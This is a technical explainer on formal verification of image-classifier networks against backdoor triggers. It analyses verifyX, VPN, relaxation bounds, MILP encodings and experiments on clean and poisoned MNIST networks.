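In the original three-image example, where the other label scores 0.3, this test fails. Image B requires $t > 0.3$ and image C requires $t < 0.7$, while image A's condition has a solution for every $t$. The combined system therefore allows any $t$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and the solver might return 0.5. With that value, the labels of B and C flip on the real network, but A's doesn't, because its target score is 0.

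When the solver's values fail, or when the solver has timed out and returned none, Pham and Sun search for a trigger by numerical optimisation. For each image they define a loss, which measures how far the trigger is from flipping it:

$$\ell_I(S) = \begin{cases} g + \epsilon & \text{if } g \ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } g < 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, both on the stamped image, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant such as $10^{-9}$. Without $\epsilon$, a tie between the two scores would have a loss of 0 and look like a success. The loss for the whole set is the sum over its images, and it is 0 only if the trigger flips every image. The optimiser, from the Python library scipy, varies the trigger pixels to minimise this sum.

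For images A, B and C the sum depends only on $t$ and is easy to work out. Leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$ terms, it comes to this:

| Trigger pixel | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The values from 0.5 to 1 mirror these, with B and C exchanged. Starting from 0.5, the optimiser can reduce the sum from 0.3 to 0.1 by moving in either direction, but it can't get below 0.1 because no trigger works on all three images. This network has a single position for the trigger, and verifyX has to return UNKNOWN, although the correct verdict is SAFE.

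The optimiser can also fail when a trigger does exist. The summed loss of a real network generally has many local minima, and the optimiser may settle in one where the loss is above 0. A failed search is therefore no evidence that the network is safe. But the optimiser works with the real network rather than the DeepPoly bounds, so loose bounds don't hinder it, and it can find a trigger after the solver's candidate has failed.

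Both the solver and the optimiser treat pixel values as real numbers, so they can find a trigger that no attacker could use if an image's pixels allow only certain values. Wurm gives a small example in which a network has one trigger pixel, which must be 0 or 1 in a genuine image. Neither value produces the target label, but 0.5 does. The same thing can happen with 256 brightness levels per pixel, although the gaps between allowed values are far smaller.

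### Why SAFE and UNSAFE are both correct

Pham and Sun prove a lemma that both verdicts are correct for the chosen images, trigger shape and target label. The UNSAFE case follows directly, because verifyX returns UNSAFE only after a concrete trigger has made the real network assign the target label to every image.

The proof that a SAFE verdict is correct starts by assuming that a working trigger exists at some position. When the network runs on each image $I$ in the set with this trigger stamped on it, the neuron values satisfy $\phi_I$, because the DeepPoly bounds contain every value the neurons can take and the attack succeeds. The trigger pixels have the same values in every run, so the runs together satisfy the combined system $\phi$. Therefore, no image can end the search early in step 3, and Gurobi can't correctly report that $\phi$ has no solution. VerifyX will then either find a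 trigger or mark the position as undecided, and both outcomes prevent a SAFE verdict.

Timeouts don't damage this argument, because verifyX, unlike the published pseudocode for VPN, treats a timeout as if the solver had found a solution.

Both verdicts apply only to the images in $X$. A trigger that flips the network's prediction on all five images in a small set may work on only a minority of other images, so Pham and Sun test it on a larger collection before they treat it as a backdoor. The search can also find triggers that nobody planted, as it did in another of their experiments on a network trained on clean data.

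Restricting the question to a fixed list of images also makes it easier in theory. Anyone who proposes a trigger can prove that it works by running the network once per image, so the question is in NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Wurm applies his result about robustness checks to the search in Pham and Sun's procedure, but that result concerns triggers that must work on every input in a region, a problem one level above NP. The linear program that verifyX solves is easier still because it comes from the bounds and not from the network itself, but this is also why verifyX sometimes has to return UNKNOWN.

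### The test on 51 clean networks

Pham and Sun tested verifyX on 51 networks that classify MNIST digits. They trained 45 small fully connected networks, 15 each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. These had three, four or five hidden layers, with between 10 and 50 neurons in each. The other six came from the benchmarks of Singh and colleagues: three larger fully connected ReLU networks, and three convolutional networks with the same structure but trained differently. All 51 were trained on clean data, and all but two classified at least 90% of digits correctly.

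For each network, Pham and Sun took the first 100 images of the MNIST test set and looked for a 3×3 trigger for each of the ten labels, which gave 510 tasks in total. Removing the images that the network misclassified or already assigned the target label would typically leave 80 to 90 images in each task.

VerifyX returned SAFE in 455 of the 510 tasks, or 89%. These included all 60 tasks on the six networks from Singh and colleagues, so the 55 tasks without a proof all involved small networks. A disproportionate share of those were tanh networks. In each of these 55 tasks, either the network has a trigger that the optimiser missed, or the bounds were too loose to rule one out.

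The large number of images made these proofs easier to obtain, because each additional image adds constraints and makes the combined system more likely to have no solution. But a SAFE verdict on many images rules out less, since a trigger that works on 95% of all images would flip all 85 randomly chosen ones only about 1.3% of the time. The 455 verdicts show that verifyX can often complete a proof over every position and all pixel values, but not that the networks are free of triggers with a 95% success rate. To test for such triggers, Pham and Sun run verifyX repeatedly on much smaller random groups.

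They also tested whether training a network to resist adversarial attacks protects it against backdoors. One of the three convolutional networks was trained normally, and the other two were trained with methods meant to make them robust, one with DiffAI and the other with projected gradient descent. Because verifyX cleared all three for every label, the comparison couldn't reveal a difference in safety.

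The running times did differ. Pham and Sun used a 16-core machine with 64 GB of memory and usually ran the ten target labels in parallel. For the largest network they ran only five at a time. The averages per target label for the six larger networks were as follows:

| Network | Average time |
|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 5 min 38 s |
| ReLU, 8 layers of 200 neurons | 48 min 34 s |
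| ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 237 min 24 s |
| Convolutional, DiffAI training | 111 min 12 s |
| Convolutional, projected gradient descent | 190 min 19 s |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 194 min 30 s |

For the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, this is about 21 seconds per position. Pham and Sun don't explain why the DiffAI network was so much faster than the other two convolutional ones. DiffAI uses abstract interpretation during training, which tends to produce tighter bounds, and these would let verifyX abandon a position after fewer images.

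The small networks took between 14 seconds and just under six hours. The slowest of them, with at most 250 hidden neurons, took longer than the network with more than 3,000, so running time evidently depends on more than size. Tanh networks took about ten times as long as ReLU and sigmoid networks of similar size, and Pham and Sun attribute this to the larger number of tanh tasks that didn't end in SAFE. In those tasks, verifyX had to check more images at more positions because fewer images ended the search early.

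### The test on 45 poisoned networks

None of those networks had a planted backdoor, so Pham and Sun ran a second experiment to test whether their method could recover a known trigger. They trained 45 new networks with the same structures as the small clean ones and poisoned each with a white 3×3 square in a corner, using a randomly chosen target label.

They then filtered the 10,000 test images in the same way as for the clean networks. They stamped the remaining images with the white square, in the position used for poisoning, and kept only those whose classification flipped. If at least 80% flipped, they searched for a trigger on the kept images, with a time limit of 120 seconds.

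The search recovered a trigger in 33 of the 45 networks, taking 50 seconds on average, and each trigger was exactly the white square that Pham and Sun had planted. The search never started on the other 12 networks. Some gave every image the target label, which left no images to test, and in the rest the white square flipped fewer than 80% of the images. Pham and Sun count all 12 as failed attacks and conclude that they found the trigger for every successful attack.

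This result is weaker than it sounds because Pham and Sun used the known trigger to choose the images, which guaranteed that one trigger would work on all of them. Someone checking an unfamiliar network can't choose images this way, and on a large random set the planted trigger would probably fail on at least one image.

The 80% threshold also excludes weaker backdoors. A trigger that worked on 70% of images would count as a failed attack, but vulnerability to it would still be a serious fault in a network that reads traffic signs.

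A white square may also be unusually easy to find. All nine of its pixels have the highest permitted value, so an optimiser that keeps brightening them will reach the trigger when it hits the limit. Brightening to the limit wouldn't find a trigger made of particular shades of grey, but Pham and Sun tested only white squares. They also don't say whether the search had to find the right corner or was given the position.

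The experiment shows that the search can recover a planted trigger from suitable images, but Pham and Sun report no run in which verifyX had to find one from randomly chosen images.

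## Why does the verifier raise false alarms?

On images A, B and C, no trigger works on all three, but verifyX returns UNKNOWN because its linear constraints allow $t=0.5$. At that value, the solver can set both of image A's hidden neurons to their upper limit of 0.25, which puts the target ahead of the other label by 0.2. In the real network, both neurons output 0, so the target is behind by 0.3.

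The solver's solution is the average of two real runs of the network. At $t=0$ the neurons output 0 and 0.5, and at $t=1$ they output 0.5 and 0. Linear constraints describe a convex region, so if two points satisfy them, every point on the line segment between them does too. A sound verifier's linear constraints must allow every real run, so they also allow the average of any two runs. The table gives the target label's lead, which is its score minus the other label's score of 0.3.

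| Image | Lead at $t=0$ | Lead at $t=1$ | Average of the two | Real lead at $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | –0.3 |
| B | –0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | –0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The same thing can happen in any network. Let $m_I(S)$ be the target's lead on image $I$ with trigger $S$. (With more than two labels, the condition below must hold for the lead over each of the others.) If two triggers $S$ and $S'$ satisfy

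$$m_I(S) + m_I(S') > 0 \quad \text{for every image } I \in X,$$

then any linear system that covers both of them has a solution with the trigger $\tfrac12(S+S')$, whether or not that trigger works. Tighter linear bounds can't remove an alarm of this kind. More images can, because each one adds an inequality that the pair of triggers has to satisfy.

### Splitting the trigger's range

The verifier can avoid the average by never putting $t=0$ and $t=1$ into the same system. Suppose it cuts the range of $t$ at 0.5 and analyses each half separately. In the lower half, the input to image A's first neuron is never positive and the input to its second neuron is never negative. Both neurons are therefore stable and their constraints are exact:

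$$0 \le t \le 0.5: \qquad z_1 = 0, \quad z_2 = 0.5 - t.$$

Image A now needs $t<0.2$, while B still needs $t>0.3$, so the lower half has no solution. In the upper half, $z_1 = t-0.5$ and $z_2 = 0$. Image A needs $t>0.8$ and C needs $t<0.7$, so that half has no solution either, and the verifier can return SAFE.

Any cut between 0.4 and 0.6 removes the alarm, even though both of A's neurons stay unstable in one of the two pieces. After a cut at 0.3, the upper piece still has solutions with $t$ between about 0.53 and 0.7, so the verifier would have to cut that piece again.

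Repeated cutting works because the bounds get tighter as the pieces shrink. If every trigger falls short by some minimum amount on at least one image, the verifier can always prove it by making the pieces small enough. In the example that amount is 0.05, because the attacker's best values, 0.25 and 0.75, each leave two images short by 0.05. If the best trigger produced an exact tie, the cutting might never end.

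The main drawback of splitting is the number of pieces. At each of the 676 positions, halving the range of each pixel in a 3×3 trigger gives $2^9 = 512$ pieces, and halving the ranges again gives 262,144. A verifier can reduce the number by splitting only the pieces that still raise an alarm, and only along the pixels that matter most, but the worst case remains exponential in the number of trigger pixels. Pham and Sun mention splitting as a way to reduce imprecision and cite earlier verifiers that use it, although their own program doesn't split.

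### Where the looseness comes from

For an unstable ReLU neuron with an input between $l$ and $u$, the gap between the upper bound and the true output is largest when the input is 0, where it equals

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

Image A's two neurons each have a gap of 0.25, and together these gaps account for the entire false score of 0.5. If $l$ and $u$ both double, the gap also doubles.

This is one reason larger triggers cause more false alarms. In the first layer, the width of a neuron's range is the sum of the absolute values of its weights on the trigger pixels. A 5×5 trigger has 25 pixels, compared with 9 for a 3×3 trigger, so if the weights are of similar size, the range is about 2.8 times as wide.

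A second kind of error arises because the bounds treat each neuron separately. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between –1 and 1. The two neurons are always equal, so the output is always 0. But at $x=0$, even the smallest triangle around the bend allows each neuron any value from 0 to 0.5. A solver can give the two neurons different values, so it finds that the output lies between –0.5 and 0.5. DeepPoly has only one lower bound per neuron, so its range is wider, from –1 to 1.

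These errors grow with depth. Suppose that small network's output feeds another ReLU neuron. The new neuron always receives 0, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable. This adds another gap, which makes the next layer's bounds even looser. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the same causes: the loss at each unstable neuron, the lost connections between neurons in a layer, and the accumulation of gaps from layer to layer.

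For tanh, much of the looseness comes from DeepPoly's choice of lines, which are 1.65 apart for inputs from –2 to 2. A better upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near $x=0.77$. Its mirror image serves as the lower line, and the two are 0.40 apart. Salman and colleagues show that the tightest convex region around tanh is bounded by two such line segments and parts of the curve. A verifier with better lines might therefore have cleared more of Pham and Sun's tanh networks without splitting, though tighter bounds on single neurons don't guarantee that.

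### Other ways to end in UNKNOWN

An UNKNOWN verdict can have causes other than loose bounds. The solver may run out of time on a system that has no solution, in which case a longer run would have produced a SAFE verdict. The optimiser may also fail to find a working trigger that exists, and the right verdict is then UNSAFE.

A small change to the three-image example shows how similar these cases can look. If the other label scores 0.24 instead of 0.3, image A flips when $t<0.26$ or $t>0.74$, B flips when $t>0.24$ and C flips when $t<0.76$. A trigger value of 0.25 now works on all three images. But the solver's constraints have hardly changed. They allow any $t$ between 0.24 and 0.76, and the solver may still return 0.5, which fails on image A. The optimiser then has to find a working value. These values lie in only two ranges, each 0.02 wide, and an optimiser that takes large steps could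 step over both. If it does, verifyX returns UNKNOWN, as it does for the original network, which is safe.

Each of the 55 undecided tasks in Pham and Sun's test on clean networks could be a missed trigger or a false alarm. Their experiment can't show which, because the program follows the same path in both cases. They also don't report how many of the 55 involved a solver timeout.

The large share of tanh networks among the 55 suggests loose bounds, but it could also mean that tanh networks have more triggers. In a later test with smaller groups of images, Pham and Sun found triggers for two target labels on a clean tanh network, each with a success rate of at least 80%. But a missed trigger in the 55 tasks would have to flip every image in a set of typically 80 to 90, and a trigger with a success rate of 80% would flip all 80 images in a random set less than once in ten million tries. A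 missed trigger would therefore have to be nearly perfect, on a network that nobody poisoned. Loose bounds or timeouts are probably the explanation for most of the 55, but only a further test could confirm this. Splitting the trigger's range might turn some of these verdicts into SAFE, and restarting the optimiser from many different points might turn others into UNSAFE.

### Splitting neurons instead of pixels

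The verifier can also split on the neurons themselves. This is called *branch and bound*, and Mao and colleagues describe it as the most effective approach to complete verification at present. For the trigger question it would work like this:

1. Compute the bounds and solve the combined system for all the images.
2. If the system has no solution, close this case. If its solution contains a trigger that works on the real network, stop and return UNSAFE.
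3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron on one of the images and create two new cases, one in which its input is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0.
4. Repeat the procedure for each new case. If every case closes, no trigger works at this position.

In each new case the chosen neuron is exact, because ReLU is linear on either side of its bend. The condition on the neuron's input also narrows the range of trigger pixel values the case must cover. In the three-image example, splitting image A's first neuron gives the cases $t-0.5 \le 0$ and $t-0.5 \ge 0$, which are the same two halves as before. With nine trigger pixels, cutting one pixel's range may leave every neuron unstable, whereas splitting on a neuron always makes at least that neuron exact.

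For a ReLU network the procedure always ends, because the network has finitely many neurons to split. Once the verifier has fixed which side of the bend each neuron is on, only a linear program remains. Wurm points out that researchers have used this fact for a decade to place verification problems in complexity classes, with an algorithm that guesses each neuron's side and then solves the linear program. Exact solvers encode the same choice with a binary variable for each unstable neuron.

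The procedure can take a very long time, however, because a neuron can be on different sides of its bend for different images. For 30 neurons and 100 images, there are up to $2^{3000}$ cases in principle. The trigger's small size rules out most of them. At a given position, a first-layer neuron's input on image $I$ is

$$c_I + \sum_{j \in P} w_j x_j,$$

where $c_I$ depends on the image but the weights $w_j$ and the trigger pixels $x_j$ do not. As the weighted sum rises, the neuron's input becomes positive on one image after another, always in the same order. For a hundred images there are thus at most 101 possible patterns for this neuron and not $2^{100}$. Later layers have no such fixed order, because their inputs depend on the trigger in a different way for each image.

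Sigmoid and tanh functions have no straight segments, so splitting a neuron's range never makes its bounds exact. Each split still tightens the bounds, and the verifier can rule out a case if its system of constraints has no solution, but the argument that the procedure always ends no longer applies.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so an alternative is to tighten the bounds. Salman and colleagues tested how much this could achieve. They used the full triangle for every ReLU neuron and computed each neuron's range by solving linear programs, which gives the tightest bounds any method of this kind can reach. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

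The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The first column of results gives the percentage of test images on which an attack succeeded or the network was wrong even without an attack. The other columns give the percentage that each method could not prove robust.

| Training and permitted change per pixel | Attack succeeded | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
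|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 53.4 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| For provable robustness, 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

In the first row, the exact solver left 13.5% of the images unproved and the best relaxation left 26.4%. At least 12.9% of the images were therefore false alarms that no method that relaxes one neuron at a time could have removed. Salman and colleagues call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier* and prove that it also applies to the corresponding dual methods, which bound the optimum of the same problem from the opposite side.

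The barrier mattered much less for the network in the last row, which its designers had trained to be easy to verify. There, the best relaxation came within three percentage points of the exact answer. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the network as well as the method, and someone checking a downloaded network cannot control how it was trained.

These are all local robustness tests, so the percentages don't apply to a nine-pixel trigger. Pham and Sun's verifier could also be improved somewhat before it reaches the barrier. DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per neuron, but the final linear program could include both $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge x$ by adding just one inequality per neuron. This wouldn't help with image A, where the upper bounds cause the alarm.

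### Relaxing several neurons together

Researchers have tried to get past the barrier by including more of the network in each relaxation. A network that computes the larger of two inputs shows how this helps. Mao and colleagues write it as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad 0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1.$$

The true output never exceeds 1, but the triangle lets the solver set both inputs to 1 and the ReLU neuron to 0.5, which gives an output of 1.5. The triangle's constraints contain only the difference $x_1-x_2$. They omit the inequality that the neuron's output is at most $1-x_2$, which holds because $x_1$ is at most 1. Adding that inequality lowers the bound to exactly 1. Rearranging the network wouldn't have helped. Mao and colleagues cite a proof in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that the triangle is inexact for every ReLU network that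 computes this function.

There are two main ways to obtain such inequalities. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a method that still handles one neuron at a time, but includes the affine step before it and the range of each of its inputs. This is enough for the maximum of two inputs. The other way is to use multi-neuron relaxations, which put joint constraints on a group of neurons. The best known is k-ReLU, which considers up to $k$ unstable neurons at once and is explained in Roth's primer. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a joint relaxation of the two neurons shows that they are equal and gives the exact output of 0. For the maximum, k-ReLU is no better than the triangle, because the network has only one unstable neuron, but a stronger relaxation that also includes the layer's stable inputs gives the exact bound.

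Mao and colleagues asked whether multi-neuron relaxations could become exact with unlimited resources, and proved that they can't. They considered the best possible relaxation of each layer, the smallest convex region that contains everything the layer can do. In their example, the first part of a network turns a square of inputs into pairs $(u_1,u_2)$. These pairs include $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but not their midpoint $(1,1)$. The rest of the network computes

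$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

which is at least 1 for every pair that the first part can produce. A convex region that contains $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ must also contain $(1,1)$, where the result is 0. The verifier's lower bound is therefore 0 at best. Larger weights in the output layer can make the error as large as one likes.

Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either, since a verifier that relaxes 99% of a network's layers together can still fail on some networks. Mao and colleagues construct such networks by inserting extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no joint constraint can cover both the first and last parts of the network. They also extend the result to sigmoid and tanh, and a 2026 version of their paper comes with all the proofs formalised in Lean, so a computer can check them. Only a joint relaxation of the whole network gives exact bounds in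 every case, and computing that is no easier than the original verification problem.

For triggers, even exact bounds on every image's scores may not be enough. DeepPoly's bounds on image A's target score, 0 and 0.5, are already exact, and so are its bounds for B and C. The false alarm still occurs because the verifier checks whether one value of $t$ can satisfy three conditions at once, and the average of the runs at $t=0$ and $t=1$ satisfies all three. One could avoid this by joining the three copies of the network and adding neurons that compute the smallest of the three leads. In the example, the smallest lead is never higher than –0.05, so an exact upper bound on it would prove the network safe. But the verifier would then have to bound a larger and deeper network exactly, which the barrier prevents in general.

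Mao and colleagues find two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds, which is possible for every ReLU network. No rewriting achieves this for single-neuron relaxations, even if the network only computes the maximum of two inputs. The general construction for multi-neuron relaxations adds layers that cut off any output outside the true range, so it needs the exact bounds in advance and is no use in practice.

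The other way is to combine multi-neuron relaxations with splitting. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more pieces with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation. They also give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. It needs fewer because it can stop splitting while some neurons are still unstable. Their comparison covers only the number of pieces, though, and each piece takes longer to analyse with the tighter relaxation. They leave the design of a practical algorithm to future work.

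## What does an exact search cost?

A verifier that describes every ReLU neuron exactly never raises a false alarm, but it takes more computing time than an approximate one. The usual tool is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which side of its bend each neuron is on.

### Four inequalities for one neuron

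Take a ReLU neuron with input $x$ and output $y$, and suppose the input always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. With one extra variable $a$, which can only be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a.$$

If $a=1$, the third inequality becomes $y \le x$. Together with $y \ge x$ this gives $y = x$, and $y \ge 0$ then means the input can't be negative. If $a=0$, the last inequality becomes $y \le 0$, so the output is 0, and $y \ge x$ means the input can't be positive. In each case the remaining inequality holds anyway, because $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$.

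If $a$ may also take fractional values, the same inequalities describe the triangle around the bend, and eliminating $a$ from the last two gives DeepPoly's upper bound. MILP solvers start with this linear program, in which every binary variable may be a fraction, and then branch and bound on the neurons by fixing the variables one at a time.

Abstract interpretation supplies the bounds $l$ and $u$. They must enclose every value the neuron's input can take. Otherwise, the encoding would omit some of the network's possible behavior, and a SAFE verdict could be wrong. In exact arithmetic, bounds that are too wide still give the right answer, but they enlarge the triangle, so the solver has to fix more variables before it can settle a case. Very wide bounds can also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept a binary variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If $u$ is 10,000 and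 the solver accepts $a=0.00001$ as 0, a neuron that should be switched off can output 0.1.

The bounds also show which neurons are stable and so need no binary variable. The winning verifier in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques. On smaller networks, it first computes tight bounds for the hidden layers and then builds the mixed-integer program from them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

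### The three images again

Images A, B and C have six hidden neurons between them, but only A's two neurons are unstable, so the exact encoding needs two binary variables. With $l=-0.5$ and $u=0.5$, the constraints for image A are

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 \ge 0, \quad z_1 \ge t-0.5, \quad z_1 \le t-0.5a_1, \quad z_1 \le 0.5a_1,\\ z_2 \ge 0, \quad z_2 \ge 0.5-t, \quad z_2 \le 1-t-0.5a_2, \quad z_2 \le 0.5a_2, \end{aligned}$$

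together with $z_1+z_2>0.3$. Image B adds $t>0.3$ and image C adds $t<0.7$. The two binary variables have four combinations:

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Possible $t$ | Needed to flip A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $t \ge 0.5$ | $t>0.8$ | conflicts with C |
| 0 | 1 | $t \le 0.5$ | $t<0.2$ | conflicts with B |
| 0 | 0 | $t = 0.5$ | impossible, the score is 0 | no solution |
| 1 | 1 | $t = 0.5$ | impossible, the score is 0 | no solution |

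None of them has a solution, so the verdict is SAFE, whereas verifyX could only return UNKNOWN. The encoding also gives a definite answer for the altered network in which the other label scores 0.24. For that network, the combination $a_1=0$, $a_2=1$ requires $t<0.26$ for A and $t>0.24$ for B, and the solver returns a value such as 0.25, which works on all three images.

Even this tiny problem may need more than one split. Setting $a_1=0$ restricts $t$ to at most 0.5, where A's second neuron is stable. But that neuron's constraints still use the old bounds, so they allow $z_2$ to be as large as $0.5(1-t)$ as long as $a_2$ may be a fraction. At $t=0.35$ this is 0.325, which exceeds 0.3, so the solver has to fix $a_2$ as well. A verifier that recomputes the bounds after each split would need only the first split.

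### One copy of the network for each image

As in verifyX, each of the $K$ images needs its own copy of the network, and the copies share only the trigger pixels. In the exact encoding, each copy also has its own binary variables.

Each copy of a neuron needs its own binary, because sharing one across copies to save variables would be unsound. The first hidden neuron in the example receives $t$ on image B and $t-1$ on image C, so for any $t$ strictly between 0 and 1 it is on for B and off for C. A shared binary can't represent both states, so the solver would find no solution for the pair, and the verifier would return SAFE even though $t=0.5$ flips both images.

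The encoding can, however, make use of the fixed order in which a first-layer neuron switches on from image to image as the trigger changes. If the neuron never switches on for image $I$ before it does for image $J$, the verifier can add

$$a_I \le a_J.$$

For a hundred images, 99 such inequalities leave only the 101 possible patterns for that neuron.

The verifier can also start with a copy for just one image, use the solver to search for a trigger, and run the network to check whether that trigger works on the other images. If it fails on one of them, the verifier adds a copy for that image and runs the solver again.

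Suppose the verifier starts with image A and the solver returns 0.9. This fails on C, so the verifier adds C, and the solver must now return a value below 0.2. If it returns 0.1, that fails on B. With B added, the system has no solution, so the verifier returns SAFE after three solver calls. Each new copy rules out every trigger that fails on the new image, so the loop ends after at most $K$ rounds. It can also end early, because if a system with five copies has no solution, the system with all hundred has none either.

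### VPN's search, one image at a time

Sun and colleagues wanted to use existing verifiers unchanged, and those verifiers were designed to analyse a single run of a network. VPN therefore builds each system of constraints from only one image and uses the remaining images only to test the solver's answer.

It calls two verifiers, Marabou and nnenum. Marabou combines a logical search through cases with linear arithmetic. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, nnenum pushes a whole set of inputs through the network, using several levels of approximation, and is still complete for ReLU networks. It can store the set as a *star set*, which describes the inputs by linear inequalities and every neuron as a linear expression in those inputs. When a neuron is unstable, an exact analysis splits the set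 in two.

For a given image, position and label, VPN does the following:

1. It asks the solver for pixel values that make the network give the image this label. If the solver proves that there are none, the search returns "invalid".
2. It stamps the values on all the images in the set. If at most $k$ of them miss the label, VPN stops and returns the trigger.
3. Otherwise it adds a constraint that the pixel values must differ from the ones it has just tried, and asks the solver again. It continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit, for example on running time.

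If the result is "invalid" for every position and every label, VPN counts the image as impossible to poison. After $k+1$ such images, it reports that the network is free of poisoning.

A trigger that flips all but at most $k$ images must flip at least one of any $k+1$, so finding $k+1$ images that no trigger can flip proves that no such trigger exists, however large the image set is. The difficulty is proving that the search has not missed a trigger.

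Excluding one combination of pixel values at a time can't exhaust a continuous range. If a trigger puts the target label strictly ahead, a small enough change to its pixels keeps the target ahead, so infinitely many other triggers flip the same image. For image A, the solver might return 0.9, then 0.91, then 0.905, and it would never run out of new values above 0.8, even though none of them can work on image C.

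Restricting the pixels to 256 levels would make the list finite, but nine pixels would still have about $5\times10^{21}$ combinations. A program that excluded a million per second would need up to 150 million years. Excluding a small box around each failed trigger is faster, but it is sound only if the verifier first proves that no trigger in the box works on the whole set.

If an image can be flipped, the search will therefore usually end by running out of time, and in the pseudocode a timeout counts as a proof. With the altered network, where the other label scores 0.24, VPN could begin with image A, try a long series of values above 0.8, reach its time limit and report the network clean with $k=0$, even though the value 0.25 flips all three images.

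The pseudocode has another gap, because it tries every label for each image, including the one the image already has. The image's original pixels satisfy the search for that label, as do infinitely many values close to them, so the solver can never prove that no values exist. Unless it finds a trigger for the whole set, the search for this label can end only at the time limit. If the pseudocode is followed literally, every "poisoning free" verdict on real-valued pixels would therefore depend on a timeout. A sound version would test each target label only on images from other classes, keep a separate count for each label, and return UNKNOWN when time runs out.

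When $k=0$, adding the failed image to the constraints, as in the three-call example above, would fix the search itself. When $k>0$, the attacker may miss some images, so the solver also has to choose which ones, which requires more integer variables.

In 2022, most verifiers read VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's standard format at the time. Ladner and colleagues list its lack of support for several runs of the same network among its weaknesses. Users could still join copies of the network by hand into a single larger one, with the trigger pixels feeding all of them. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports several runs.

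### The triggers VPN found in poisoned networks

An UNSAFE answer from VPN doesn't depend on any of this, because VPN has tested the trigger on real images. All the VPN results that Sun and colleagues report are UNSAFE.

Sun's group trained four networks on MNIST data poisoned with a white square in the bottom right corner and the target label 7. Two were fully connected, with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, and VPN searched these with Marabou. The other two were convolutional, with about 75,000 and 746,000 parameters, and the group used them only to test the triggers that VPN had found. Each search used a set of 16 images and a 3×3 trigger block, with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

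They report four triggers, three from the smaller fully connected network and one from the larger. The table lists each trigger's success rate on the test images.

| Trigger found on | 10 neurons per layer | 20 neurons per layer | Smaller convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons per layer | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| 10 neurons per layer | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
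| 10 neurons per layer | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| 20 neurons per layer | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

On the network where VPN found them, the triggers worked on 94.7% to 96.7% of images. The planted white square worked on 99.9% of images for the smaller network and 99.1% for the larger. VPN's triggers did not always match the square's pixel values or position. The success rates seem to include the roughly one-tenth of test images that already show a 7, so the lowest rate, 39.9%, is less impressive than it looks.

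These rates are much higher than the search required. For the MNIST experiment, the group set $k$ to 15 out of 16, so VPN stopped at the first trigger that flipped a single image. In effect, the experiment solved a one-image problem and then measured how well the trigger generalised. VPN never used the step that excludes failed values, which is meant to find a trigger that works on many images.

The planted backdoors were apparently so strong that the first trigger values found to flip one image to a 7 also flipped most others. A weaker backdoor might be harder to find, and Sun's group don't say how many other triggers VPN found or how well those worked.

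Taken literally, the pseudocode would also succeed immediately without a backdoor, because it tolerates 15 misses. Given an image of a 3 and the label 3, the solver could return the original pixels, and one of the 16 images would then have that label. The program used in the experiments presumably avoids this case.

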